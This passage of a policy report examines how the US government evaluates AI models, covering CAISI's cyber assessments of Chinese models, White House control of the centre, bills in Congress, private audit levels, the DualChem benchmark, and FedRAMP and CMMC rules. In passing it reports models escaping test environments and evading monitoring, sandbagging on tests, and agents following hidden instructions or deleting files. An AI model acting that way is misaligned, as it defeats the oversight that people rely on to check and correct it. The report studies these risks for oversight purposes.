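PortBench complicates the argument for civilian testing on grounds of openness. It was among the most informative tests in both assessments, but outsiders can't check it because CAISI keeps the questions secret, for the same reason the NSA would. In May CAISI promised to describe the test in depth, which is more than the NSA has offered for its benchmark. A description would let outsiders criticise the design, but they still couldn't repeat the measurement.

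UK AISI and CAISI tested a third Chinese model together. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The two institutes had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

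The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it initial access and directed it to attack. They also listed what made the exercise easier than a real attack: nobody was defending the network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a way to complete it. Neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights, but their findings are useful to a small public office with old software, and they arrived while the office still had a few days to install updates.

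Open reporting also lets outsiders find discrepancies. CAISI's July assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Six days later, the joint assessment gave the same model 24% on the same benchmark without explaining the difference. The difference is too small to change any conclusion, but a reader could ask CAISI about it, whereas nobody outside government could ask the NSA a similar question.

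### What stopped in June 2026

In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). NIST's list of publications does not support so broad a claim.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relying on a Wall Street Journal report, says officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the new executive order. As reported, this original restriction was narrower and did not cover the testing itself or general guidance.

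Even the pause on model reports was short or had an exception. CAISI published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, and its next ones, of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, after the instruction. It later published one on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The centre also issued guidance on handling AI incidents, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task is open for comment until February 2027. The White House may have lifted the pause or never applied it to Chinese models, but neither it nor NIST appears to have explained which.

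Outsiders lack reports on American models, but those had stopped long before the June instruction. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of American models before release. Since mid-2025, every model assessment on NIST's list has been of a Chinese model, starting with *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and continuing in November 2025 with an assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI rated the most capable Chinese model at its release. About half a dozen assessments are public, compared with more than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026. The June instruction therefore stopped very little of what CAISI had been publishing about American companies, and its main effect there was probably to make such reports less likely to resume.

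Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. CAISI can download an open Chinese model and owes its developer nothing, whereas an American company that hands over an unreleased model expects confidentiality. But confidentiality doesn't explain CAISI's silence about American models after their release, when anyone can buy access. CAISI plainly has test results for these models, because it publishes some of them as comparisons for the Chinese ones.

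The gap is a particular problem for government users because the most detailed public assessments from the government's own testers cover models that the Defense Department's portal does not offer. An agency official who wants to know how easily GPT-5.5 can be hijacked has to look for the answer in a chart in a report about GLM-5.2. CAISI can share more with agencies privately, and it has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for purchase. That helps those agencies, but outside researchers cannot check the private results.

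CAISI publishes full reports only on foreign competitors of American firms, and it belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American business. This weakens the claim that a civilian institute treats every developer alike, though CAISI may well run identical tests on everyone. However careful the measurements are, a sceptical reader in Beijing, or even Brussels, could fairly call the published reports advertising for American firms.

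### Directors, money and the White House

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI and lost the job after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, and that accounts of the decision attribute it partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Transformer also reports that in May the Commerce Department removed details of the three new testing agreements from its website without explanation.

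The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* that the British institute has ten times the centre's staff and funding. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, which is modest for people AI companies also want to hire, the centre's whole budget would pay for 40 of them and leave nothing for computing.

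Control of the centre has moved towards the White House. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

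Critics quoted in that story fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, though the story gives no example of a changed result. But the administration wants agencies to adopt frontier models quickly, and under this arrangement the people responsible for that policy may be among the first to learn that a model did badly, and they could withhold the finding without falsifying anything.

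Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. These arguments have some merit. In 2026 the government restricted or delayed several frontier models within weeks of one another, and a careful report is of little use if it arrives after such a decision. UK AISI also sits inside a ministry, so distance from politicians can't be the only thing that makes an institute good.

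But the money had not arrived by November, and prominence has drawbacks as well as benefits for a measuring body. Moving three senior people out of a small organisation also removes some of the expertise that was supposed to gain influence. The White House could ask for earlier results without moving the staff. Published reports, a permanent director and a weekly briefing for the president's advisers would meet most of the stated need for coordination.

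### Proposals for a legal footing

An executive order led to the institute, and a commerce secretary re-established it as a centre under a different name. Another order or secretary could change it again as easily. Senators Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the centre a basis in law.

Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, went further in a letter to the White House on 13 October 2026. They were responding to reports that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and evaded monitoring, and that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, they want CAISSI to have the budget and expertise to keep up with frontier models, and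 the Energy Department and its national laboratories to test models too.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that the senators ask CAISSI to lead work on measurable standards, including standards for the environments where companies train and test their models, so that an agent can't break out of a test or exceed its permissions. They would also open testing to universities and qualified private evaluators. The standards for training and testing environments are the most directly useful proposal for agencies, because an agent that escapes a developer's test environment might also escape an agency's. However, the senators' letter is not binding. One of its two addressees, Kratsios, was already helping to manage the centre, according to The Information's sources.

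*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would create binding powers, none of which is law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who would do the testing and how much the government could demand.

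The FRONTIER Act is the lightest proposal. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the original version in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill set duties according to a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports, and aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing, so a civilian agency would supervise the testers but might not run the tests itself.

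Only the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models itself. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The centre could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight.

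Powers like these would end the dependence on goodwill, since a developer could no longer avoid a test by declining to sign an agreement. But companies now volunteer models with the safeguards removed to a body that can't punish them for what it finds. A company facing a regulator has reason to involve its lawyers and hand over only what the law requires. Evaluators based inside the company could partly make up for this, because they would see more than the company chose to send them.

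A statute wouldn't automatically make the centre independent of the White House either. All three proposals place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss, and under the SAFE AI Act that secretary could block a model's release. Approving a model for release is also a different decision from approving it for government work.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also start only after 18 months, though the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's best model eight months behind the American frontier, so an open model could match today's best closed ones well before most of the Act takes effect.

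## The case for independent private evaluators

The NSA and CAISI both answer to a president who wants agencies to adopt AI quickly. CAISI is also small, and its leadership keeps changing. Developers have far more money, but an agency has little reason to trust their evaluations of their own models. Supporters of private evaluators would therefore have outside specialists do most of the testing, since they neither sell the model nor work for the officials who want to use it. The government would set the rules for these specialists and discipline those who did careless work.

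Other industries have long relied on outside inspectors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, trace one system back to 1865, when a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. An expert could have found the fault beforehand, but few boiler owners arranged regular checks. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, and TÜV organisations now inspect cars and certify medical devices.

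Financial auditing is probably the closest parallel. A company shows its auditor records that it would never publish, and investors get a signed opinion on whether the accounts are right. An AI developer has similar secrets, and an agency that buys its model needs the same kind of opinion. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors themselves.

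### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Several of its many co-authors work for evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would probably get more work if governments adopted the plan. That isn't a reason to dismiss the proposal, and the paper openly describes the weaknesses of current evaluations.

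They define an audit as a third party verifying a frontier developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". For example, if a company claims that its model failed a test of hacking skill, the auditor might run the test again. The auditor might also measure something the company made no claim about.

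The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Its scope is broader than most of what CAISSI publishes. It would cover cases where an agent permanently deletes important files, but exclude failures that don't cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. A chatbot that misquotes a benefits rule could therefore fall outside the audit, although thousands of such mistakes would matter a great deal to a benefits office.

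Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because even a sound test of one model can miss risks elsewhere in the company. A developer may have a well-behaved public product but supply a government customer with a version that has different safeguards. Or it may protect its public service well but guard the model's weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. An auditor who tested only the public product would detect neither situation.

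### The four AI Assurance Levels

AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusion, not how safe a model is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible. A purchasing office could easily mistake a higher level for a better product.

| Level | Confidence | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible (forecast of January 2026) |
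|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The authors call the costs very uncertain, and the two later dates depended on large investments starting soon.

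At AAL-1, the auditor studies one system from outside, with more access than a customer has. It can test several versions of the model, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company also supplies some internal documents and written statements about how it trained the model, which the auditor largely takes on trust. This kind of audit can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. It would miss abilities that take skill to draw out, systems the company didn't mention, and anything the company hid.

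METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has also read the unredacted version of a safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Such a statement could be useful to an agency that can't see the redacted material.

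An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It gets a partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of the training logs, records of past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments. It repeats some of the company's tests and looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests. It also checks that the model it examined is the one customers receive. These checks can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but a company could still deceive the auditor in areas the auditor didn't sample.

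For a government buyer, the most valuable check that AAL-2 adds may be the one confirming that customers receive the model the auditor tested. Without it, the agency would have to take the developer's word that it did.

AAL-3 gives the auditors full access to all the company's models and the authority to investigate any system, process or decision. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and the certificate lapses automatically when something important changes. Someone other than the audited company must pay them. The auditors should catch most concealment, but they still have to assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

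AAL-4 is meant to hold up even if a company with ample resources is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would carry out unannounced inspections, use records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and take apart samples of the hardware. This level is intended for arms control, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Governments would probably have to take part, because some of the work needs security clearances.

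"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. Both are modest requests. AAL-1 would not detect a dishonest developer, and the paper does not claim that it would.

### Where evaluations fell short in January 2026

Brundage and colleagues compare existing evaluations with their ideal and find large gaps on all nine dimensions they consider: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, scale, independence and the maturity of the field.

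Public reports are sparse, and some developers do not name the evaluators they use. Most evaluators have little more access than a paying customer. They rarely get more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days, and they have a fraction of the developer's computing power. Each works under its own confidential contract, so outsiders can't easily compare results. Most evaluations happen only once, and the developer may change the product afterwards without having it evaluated again.

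The field consists of a few specialised organisations and government institutes. They mostly test models and seldom look at how developers manage risk. Only a few developers take part, all voluntarily, and an evaluator that upsets one may lose access to its next model.

An outdated snapshot would be a bigger problem for an agency than a sparse report. The agency can ask the developer for more detail before it signs a contract, but it may never learn that the model has changed since the snapshot.

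### The "auditor of auditors"

Private auditors can also be lazy or too friendly with their clients. Brundage and colleagues therefore want policymakers to create a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation when that work falls short. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match. The government would approve its standards, but the body would sit outside the civil service so it could pay enough to hire people AI companies also want.

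To reduce the risk of capture, the proposal also calls for a large share of the board to come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single one controls the board. This would suit an international market, but the Pentagon seems very unlikely to accept foreign appointees on a board that governs audits of its own suppliers.

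The body also would not remove politics from AI testing entirely, since a White House that disliked a tough standard could refuse to approve it. But refusing to approve a finished standard would probably attract more notice than leaving a test report unpublished, which is an advantage over the arrangements at CAISSI.

No law has created such a body for frontier AI in the United States, although two bills before Congress would rely on independent verification organisations. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues see public procurement as a middle course between a general legal duty and doing nothing. A government could refuse to buy AI services for health or defence until an accredited auditor had examined the developer for stated risks and at a stated assurance level. They also want procurement rules to require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI-related harm.

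They concede that procurement rules cannot reach every developer, since some sell nothing to government. This is a serious limit for public safety in general, but not for AI used inside government, because the relevant developers want government contracts.

Delay is a bigger problem for agencies. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and NSPM-11 leaves the national security agencies little time. If each audit covered a single model, the developer might replace the model before the audit finished. An audit of the company stays valid longer, because how a company guards its weights or approves releases changes more slowly than its products. The auditor could then check each new model quickly and review the company's management again once or twice a year.

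### How the developers see it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, sees a narrower role for outside evaluators. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes approaches that members use or have considered, and divides the work into three functions.

The Forum calls the first function confirmation, in which an outsider checks work the developer has already done. The outsider may repeat a test whose result was surprising or close to a danger threshold. It may ask whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking skill or just skill at solving puzzles. It may also look for weak steps in the developer's whole argument for releasing a model.

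In a robustness assessment, outsiders apply their own methods and may attack the safeguards as a criminal would. In supplementation, they lend the developer skills or staff it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might help design a test without judging the company's claims.

Developers decide when to use private evaluators. According to the Forum, outside assessment is most useful when a model approaches or passes a threshold for dangerous capabilities, when the safeguards are new, or when the subject is so specialised or secret that the developer lacks the necessary data or expertise. For a model far below the thresholds, a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough.

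Both accounts find that few organisations can do this work well and that a lack of common standards makes results hard to compare. They disagree partly because they cover different subjects, since the Forum excluded broader auditing and checks of legal compliance.

They still differ over whom an outside assessment is for. The Forum thinks it mainly helps a developer make better decisions and complements the company's internal work. Brundage and colleagues want a conclusion that a sceptical outsider can rely on. The Forum would even let a company's own staff carry out some open-ended assessments if they were sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests, but Brundage and colleagues do not count such staff as independent.

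The Forum and Brundage and colleagues also disagree about how much access assessors should have. The Forum would give them "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights, with good reason, since every extra person with access could leak information. Brundage and colleagues would reduce that risk with secure rooms, monitored computers and legal penalties. At the higher levels, they would let auditors investigate anything they found suspicious, which an assessor can't do with only the information the developer considers necessary.

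The Forum's approach probably makes some of the products a government agency buys safer. But if a developer decided its model was too far below the thresholds to need an outside check, the approach cannot assure the agency about that developer. An agency that wanted that assurance would itself have to require an outside assessment.

### Federally funded research centres

Federally funded research and development centres, which do technical work for government under long-term agreements, are a middle option between private firms and government testers. In the Federation of American Scientists proposal, Liu would have the Defense Department choose assessors from these centres. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. All have experience with AI and cybersecurity.

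These centres do not depend on developers' money, because the agreements with their government sponsors restrict the work they can do for anyone else. They have no stake in whether a model is a covered frontier model. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, just as FedRAMP officials authorise a cloud product after an outside assessor has examined it.

Liu does not quantify the extra time or money. The agencies would save some effort because the centres already have defence contracts and technical staff. But the assessment would have to fit into the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. A research centre could complete something like AAL-1 in that time if it started immediately, but it could not complete AAL-2.

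The centres are independent of the companies selling AI, but they depend on the Defense Department, which buys it. The department funds the centres, runs GenAI.mil and contains the NSA, whose benchmark they would check. A centre might hesitate to tell its main sponsor that the benchmark is poor. Still, someone outside the office that wrote the benchmark would see the results, which would address much of Liu's complaint about the NSA Director's double role. The results would probably stay classified, so they would do little to help a civilian agency choose a chatbot.

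### DualChem, a private test for government

Private companies already write AI tests for government evaluators to use. In February 2025, Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells data for training AI models, signed a research agreement with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The first result was DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale released on 28 October 2026.

Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government chose the benchmark's subject. Government specialists also advised on its scope and question categories. Chemists then wrote 600 questions that could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. A question might be about how to synthesise a protein, since the same process can produce a useful material or a dangerous one.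 Many older safety tests use openly malicious requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

Scale ran more than 30 models on the questions. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models answered about 50% correctly on average, and the best about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored around 32% without AI and 48% with it.

The models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. GLM-5.2 behaved similarly in CAISI's hacking tests. A high refusal rate would not necessarily be better, because many people who ask such questions are students and researchers.

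DualChem shows that the division of labour can work. The government knew which danger it was worried about, and Scale knew how to recruit chemists and build a test. Fenkell told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions, and that Scale could "easily" repeat the exercise in other fields. But the first benchmark appeared 20 months after the agreement, which is weak evidence that private evaluators are much faster. The upheaval at the government's testing centre may have caused some of the delay.

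Scale has also built a test that is closer to ordinary office work. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,860 legal scenarios under Singapore law, which Scale built with the country's media and technology regulator. It tests whether a model notices that it needs more facts before it answers. A benefits office could learn more from a test like that than from DualChem.

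### When a supplier writes the test

Scale has business reasons to care how the models score, because it writes tests for its own customers' products. Its frontier data team helps improve models for laboratories including OpenAI and Google, and Meta is one of its backers, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta in 2025, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026).

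A company in this position might avoid questions that would embarrass a big client. Even if everyone involved is honest, the company may recruit similar experts to write training material for a developer and test questions for the government. If the training material resembles the test questions, the developer's model will score better without being any safer, and a rival that buys its data elsewhere will look worse. Scale refuses to sell data to Chinese laboratories, so their models would be at a disadvantage.

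Scale rightly keeps the DualChem questions from developers so that models can't learn the answers. But Scale also sells training data, and outsiders have to trust it to keep that business separate from its evaluations. The results are mildly reassuring on this point, because Scale reported that models identify a danger and answer anyway, an unfavorable result for its customers.

Selling to the government creates different incentives. Fenkell (2026) writes in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that Scale has done national security work since 2020 and that its systems have run on classified networks for years. A company that hopes to sell the government more tests has a reason to find gaps that need testing, but also a reason not to upset an administration that wants good news about AI. Faisal reports that Scale is restructuring around business and government clients, which could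 make it depend less on AI laboratories and more on officials.

Government could limit the damage fairly cheaply by having CAISSI keep the final test questions itself, commission tests in the same field from two companies, and require each company to disclose which developers it supplies.

### Too few evaluators, and audits on paper

The most practical objection to private auditing is that few people can do it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, including staff at government institutes. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. UK AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff.

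These numbers also weaken part of the case for private evaluators. Britain has shown that a government can hire many specialists if it is willing to pay for them. CAISI is small at least partly because the United States has chosen to spend so little on it, and the same government might spend just as little on supervising private auditors.

Proponents reply that the pool of evaluators can grow. A large accounting or security firm could lead an audit and subcontract biology or model testing to specialists. Academics and graduate students already have many of the skills and could train for accreditation. Legal protection would also help, since a small auditor may refuse to audit the riskiest models for fear that the developer will sue. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably cover most frontier developers at the lower assurance levels, but they admit that it could not supply the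 highest levels for everyone.

That seems plausible for AAL-1. Classified work is harder because the auditors would also need security clearances. If agencies demanded audits before there were enough auditors, the audits would be rushed. The paper acknowledges this danger and calls for measuring the supply of auditors first.

Another objection is that audits turn into paperwork. The auditor checks off documents, the company learns which documents to produce, and nobody examines the AI model closely. Inspectors at the PCAOB, on which the "auditor of auditors" is based, have repeatedly found financial auditors following procedures mechanically, long after the reforms that followed Enron. A similar body for AI may not prevent the same problem.

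Brundage and colleagues cite the same record and propose audits designed to avoid repeating it. They would keep an audit's goals fixed but let its methods change as models improve. Auditors would choose their own tests, attack the system as a real opponent would, and widen the inquiry when something looked wrong. A company would find it much harder to prepare for a skilled attacker whose plan it hasn't seen than for a checklist.

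These measures should help, but they don't give the auditor a standard to judge the company against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards, and that companies' own policies are often vague or allow a lot of risk before requiring action. Even a careful AAL-3 audit could therefore take years and confirm only that a company had followed its own undemanding policies. An agency can avoid this by writing its own requirements into the contract and having the auditor check them. These could include the highest attack success rate the agency will accept, or how soon the developer must report a change to the model.

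## The case for security controls and contracts over test scores

An ordinary security engineer can check many of the requirements an agency could write into a contract, without an AI evaluator. The engineer can find out whether an assistant can open the payroll database, whether the system logs each request, and how quickly the vendor installs security updates. Some people would base the standard for government AI mainly on facts like these.

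The best argument for security controls and contracts is that a test score describes one version of a model in one set-up. Rewording the prompt can change the score, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2 in mathematics, and so can the developer's next update. Permissions are more stable than scores. An agent without permission to delete records still can't delete them after an update, even if an attacker persuades it to try.

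Security controls also have established institutions to support them. The federal government has assessed cloud services since 2011, and defence suppliers have spent years preparing for cybersecurity checks, so agencies and suppliers know what evidence to produce. No comparable rulebook exists for model behaviour, and an agency that waited for one would have nothing to enforce in the meantime.

### How a cloud service gets through FedRAMP

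When civil servants use a commercial chatbot, the model often runs on the vendor's or a cloud company's computers, outside the agency's buildings. FedRAMP lets every agency reuse one security assessment of such a service.

The programme is partway through an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025 and relies less on long written plans and more on evidence that software can collect automatically. The new rules have applied to new 20x applicants since 4 July 2026 and will cover existing certifications from January 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* says the programme intends to revise its rules every year. Annual revision suits AI much better than the seven years agencies had to move to the current standard for cryptographic modules.

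A provider first chooses one of four classes. Class A is a starting point for newcomers, while Classes B, C and D replace the old low, moderate and high levels. The 20x route opened to Classes B and C on 31 August 2026. Class D was still in pilot in June, when FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set out the dates.

The provider then collects evidence about its security. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 things for the provider to show, a few of which are optional. One is that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs. Others cover logging changes, limiting network traffic, encrypting information, monitoring third-party software for new flaws, and practising recovery from a failure. An independent assessor examines the evidence, and FedRAMP decides whether to certify the service.

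Before an agency can use a FedRAMP-certified service, it still has to read the evidence, consider its own use of the service and issue its own authorisation to operate. FedRAMP used to call its certification an "authorization", and FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that far too many people took this to mean the whole government had accepted the risk.

The provider's duties continue after certification. Every quarter it must report incidents, planned changes and any weaknesses it has decided to accept. For serious incidents in a Class D service, it must send a first report within 15 minutes. A provider that neglects these duties loses its certification. These continuing duties give the security regime an advantage over most evaluations of frontier models, which happen only once.

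The new rules are stricter in some areas but looser on encryption. FedRAMP now expects validated encryption only for sensitive data, and it no longer assumes all federal data is sensitive. The provider documents where it uses validated cryptographic modules, and the agency must decide whether that suits its plans.

### New models on an approved service

In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritizing conversational AI services. Its criteria (FedRAMP, 2025) required single sign-on, role-based access, and a guarantee that anything a model learned from an agency's data would stay with that agency unless the agency agreed otherwise. Services also needed proven demand, usually from at least five large agencies. No criterion concerned how accurately the model answered or how well it resisted manipulation.

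The first service on the list was ChatGPT Enterprise. GSA promised in *AI in Action* (2025) that AI services would no longer need a sponsoring agency before they applied. In April 2026, about eight months after the priority scheme began, OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and for the service agencies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. DualChem, a single chemistry benchmark, took 20 months. The two jobs are quite different, but the comparison supports the claim that government can check controls now.

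It checks the service around the model. The 46 indicators would apply with little change to a payroll website, and none of them covers what an AI model says or does.

The rules on changes show this most clearly. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) divides significant changes into three kinds. A provider can make routine changes, such as ordinary software patches, without telling anyone. It must notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing an "adaptive" change, and give 30 business days' notice before starting a "transformative" one.

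Adding a model to an approved AI service counts as an adaptive change if no federal data goes to a new service. Training a model on federal data, or sending that data to another company's AI, can count as transformative. The distinction makes sense for protecting data, because a new model on the same servers uses the same encryption and logging. But the new model may follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored, and staff could use it for two weeks before their agency learns of the change.

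A provider could add a model such as GPT-5.6 through the notification process, which OpenAI has said it will use to expand what its government service offers. An agency that wants to test each model first would have to secure that right in its contract, or block new models until its staff have reviewed them.

### CMMC and the suspension of outside checks

FedRAMP covers cloud services that agencies use. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers the Defense Department's contractors and protects government information on their own computers. A developer that sells AI to the department could have duties under both.

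According to *About CMMC*, from the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name), a contractor first works out what information it will hold. If it will hold only routine contract information, it needs Level 1, which has 15 basic requirements. It checks itself every year and formally affirms that it complies with all of them.

Sensitive unclassified information requires Level 2, which has 110 requirements from a NIST publication on protecting such information. The contractor carries out an assessment every three years and affirms its compliance every year. It may leave some gaps open at first but must close them within 180 days. It enters the assessment results in a department database and can't win the contract without the right level. The same conditions apply to subcontractors that hold the information.

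Self-assessment was supposed to be only the first phase of CMMC. In the second, outside assessors were due to start checking Level 2 contractors on 10 November 2026. The Department of War suspended the second phase on 13 July. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), it blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that it said were driving innovative companies away. Contracting officers must also remove requirements for outside or government-run assessments from existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The department still runs some assessments itself.

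Third-party certification was expensive for small companies. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate of up to about $593,800 per firm. That is near the top of the cost range Brundage and colleagues gave for their simplest audit of a frontier developer, usually a far richer company. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also blamed "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to MeriTalk.

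The Pentagon could not find enough assessors for passwords, logs and encryption, although engineers have understood those for decades. This shortage weakens the case for controls, even though supporters can fairly point out that only a few hundred people in the world evaluate frontier models from outside. Controls are easier to check than a model's behaviour, but checking them still requires enough assessors.

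SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked industry about the programme, and that over half supported the suspension. Contractors had an obvious interest in supporting it. Davies also wants a more dynamic system that depends less on assessments at a single point in time, and people often make the same complaint about AI tests.

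Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong moment to loosen the standard. Federal News Network reported in *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) that the department's reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

Self-assessment does have some legal force. The contract still requires the contractor to protect the department's information, and a company that falsely claims to comply risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady run of settlements over cybersecurity promises during 2025. But someone has to discover the false claim before a lawsuit can begin, and that usually happens after the damage is done.

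### What Congress ordered for military AI

Before the suspension, Congress had chosen CMMC as a base for AI security rules. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the defence secretary to develop a security framework for the AI the department acquires.

The law covers more than the finished model, according to its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must protect source code, model weights, training data and the developer's methods. It must address insider threats, staff training, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, theft and accidental exposure. It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and assess commercial products that monitor AI systems.

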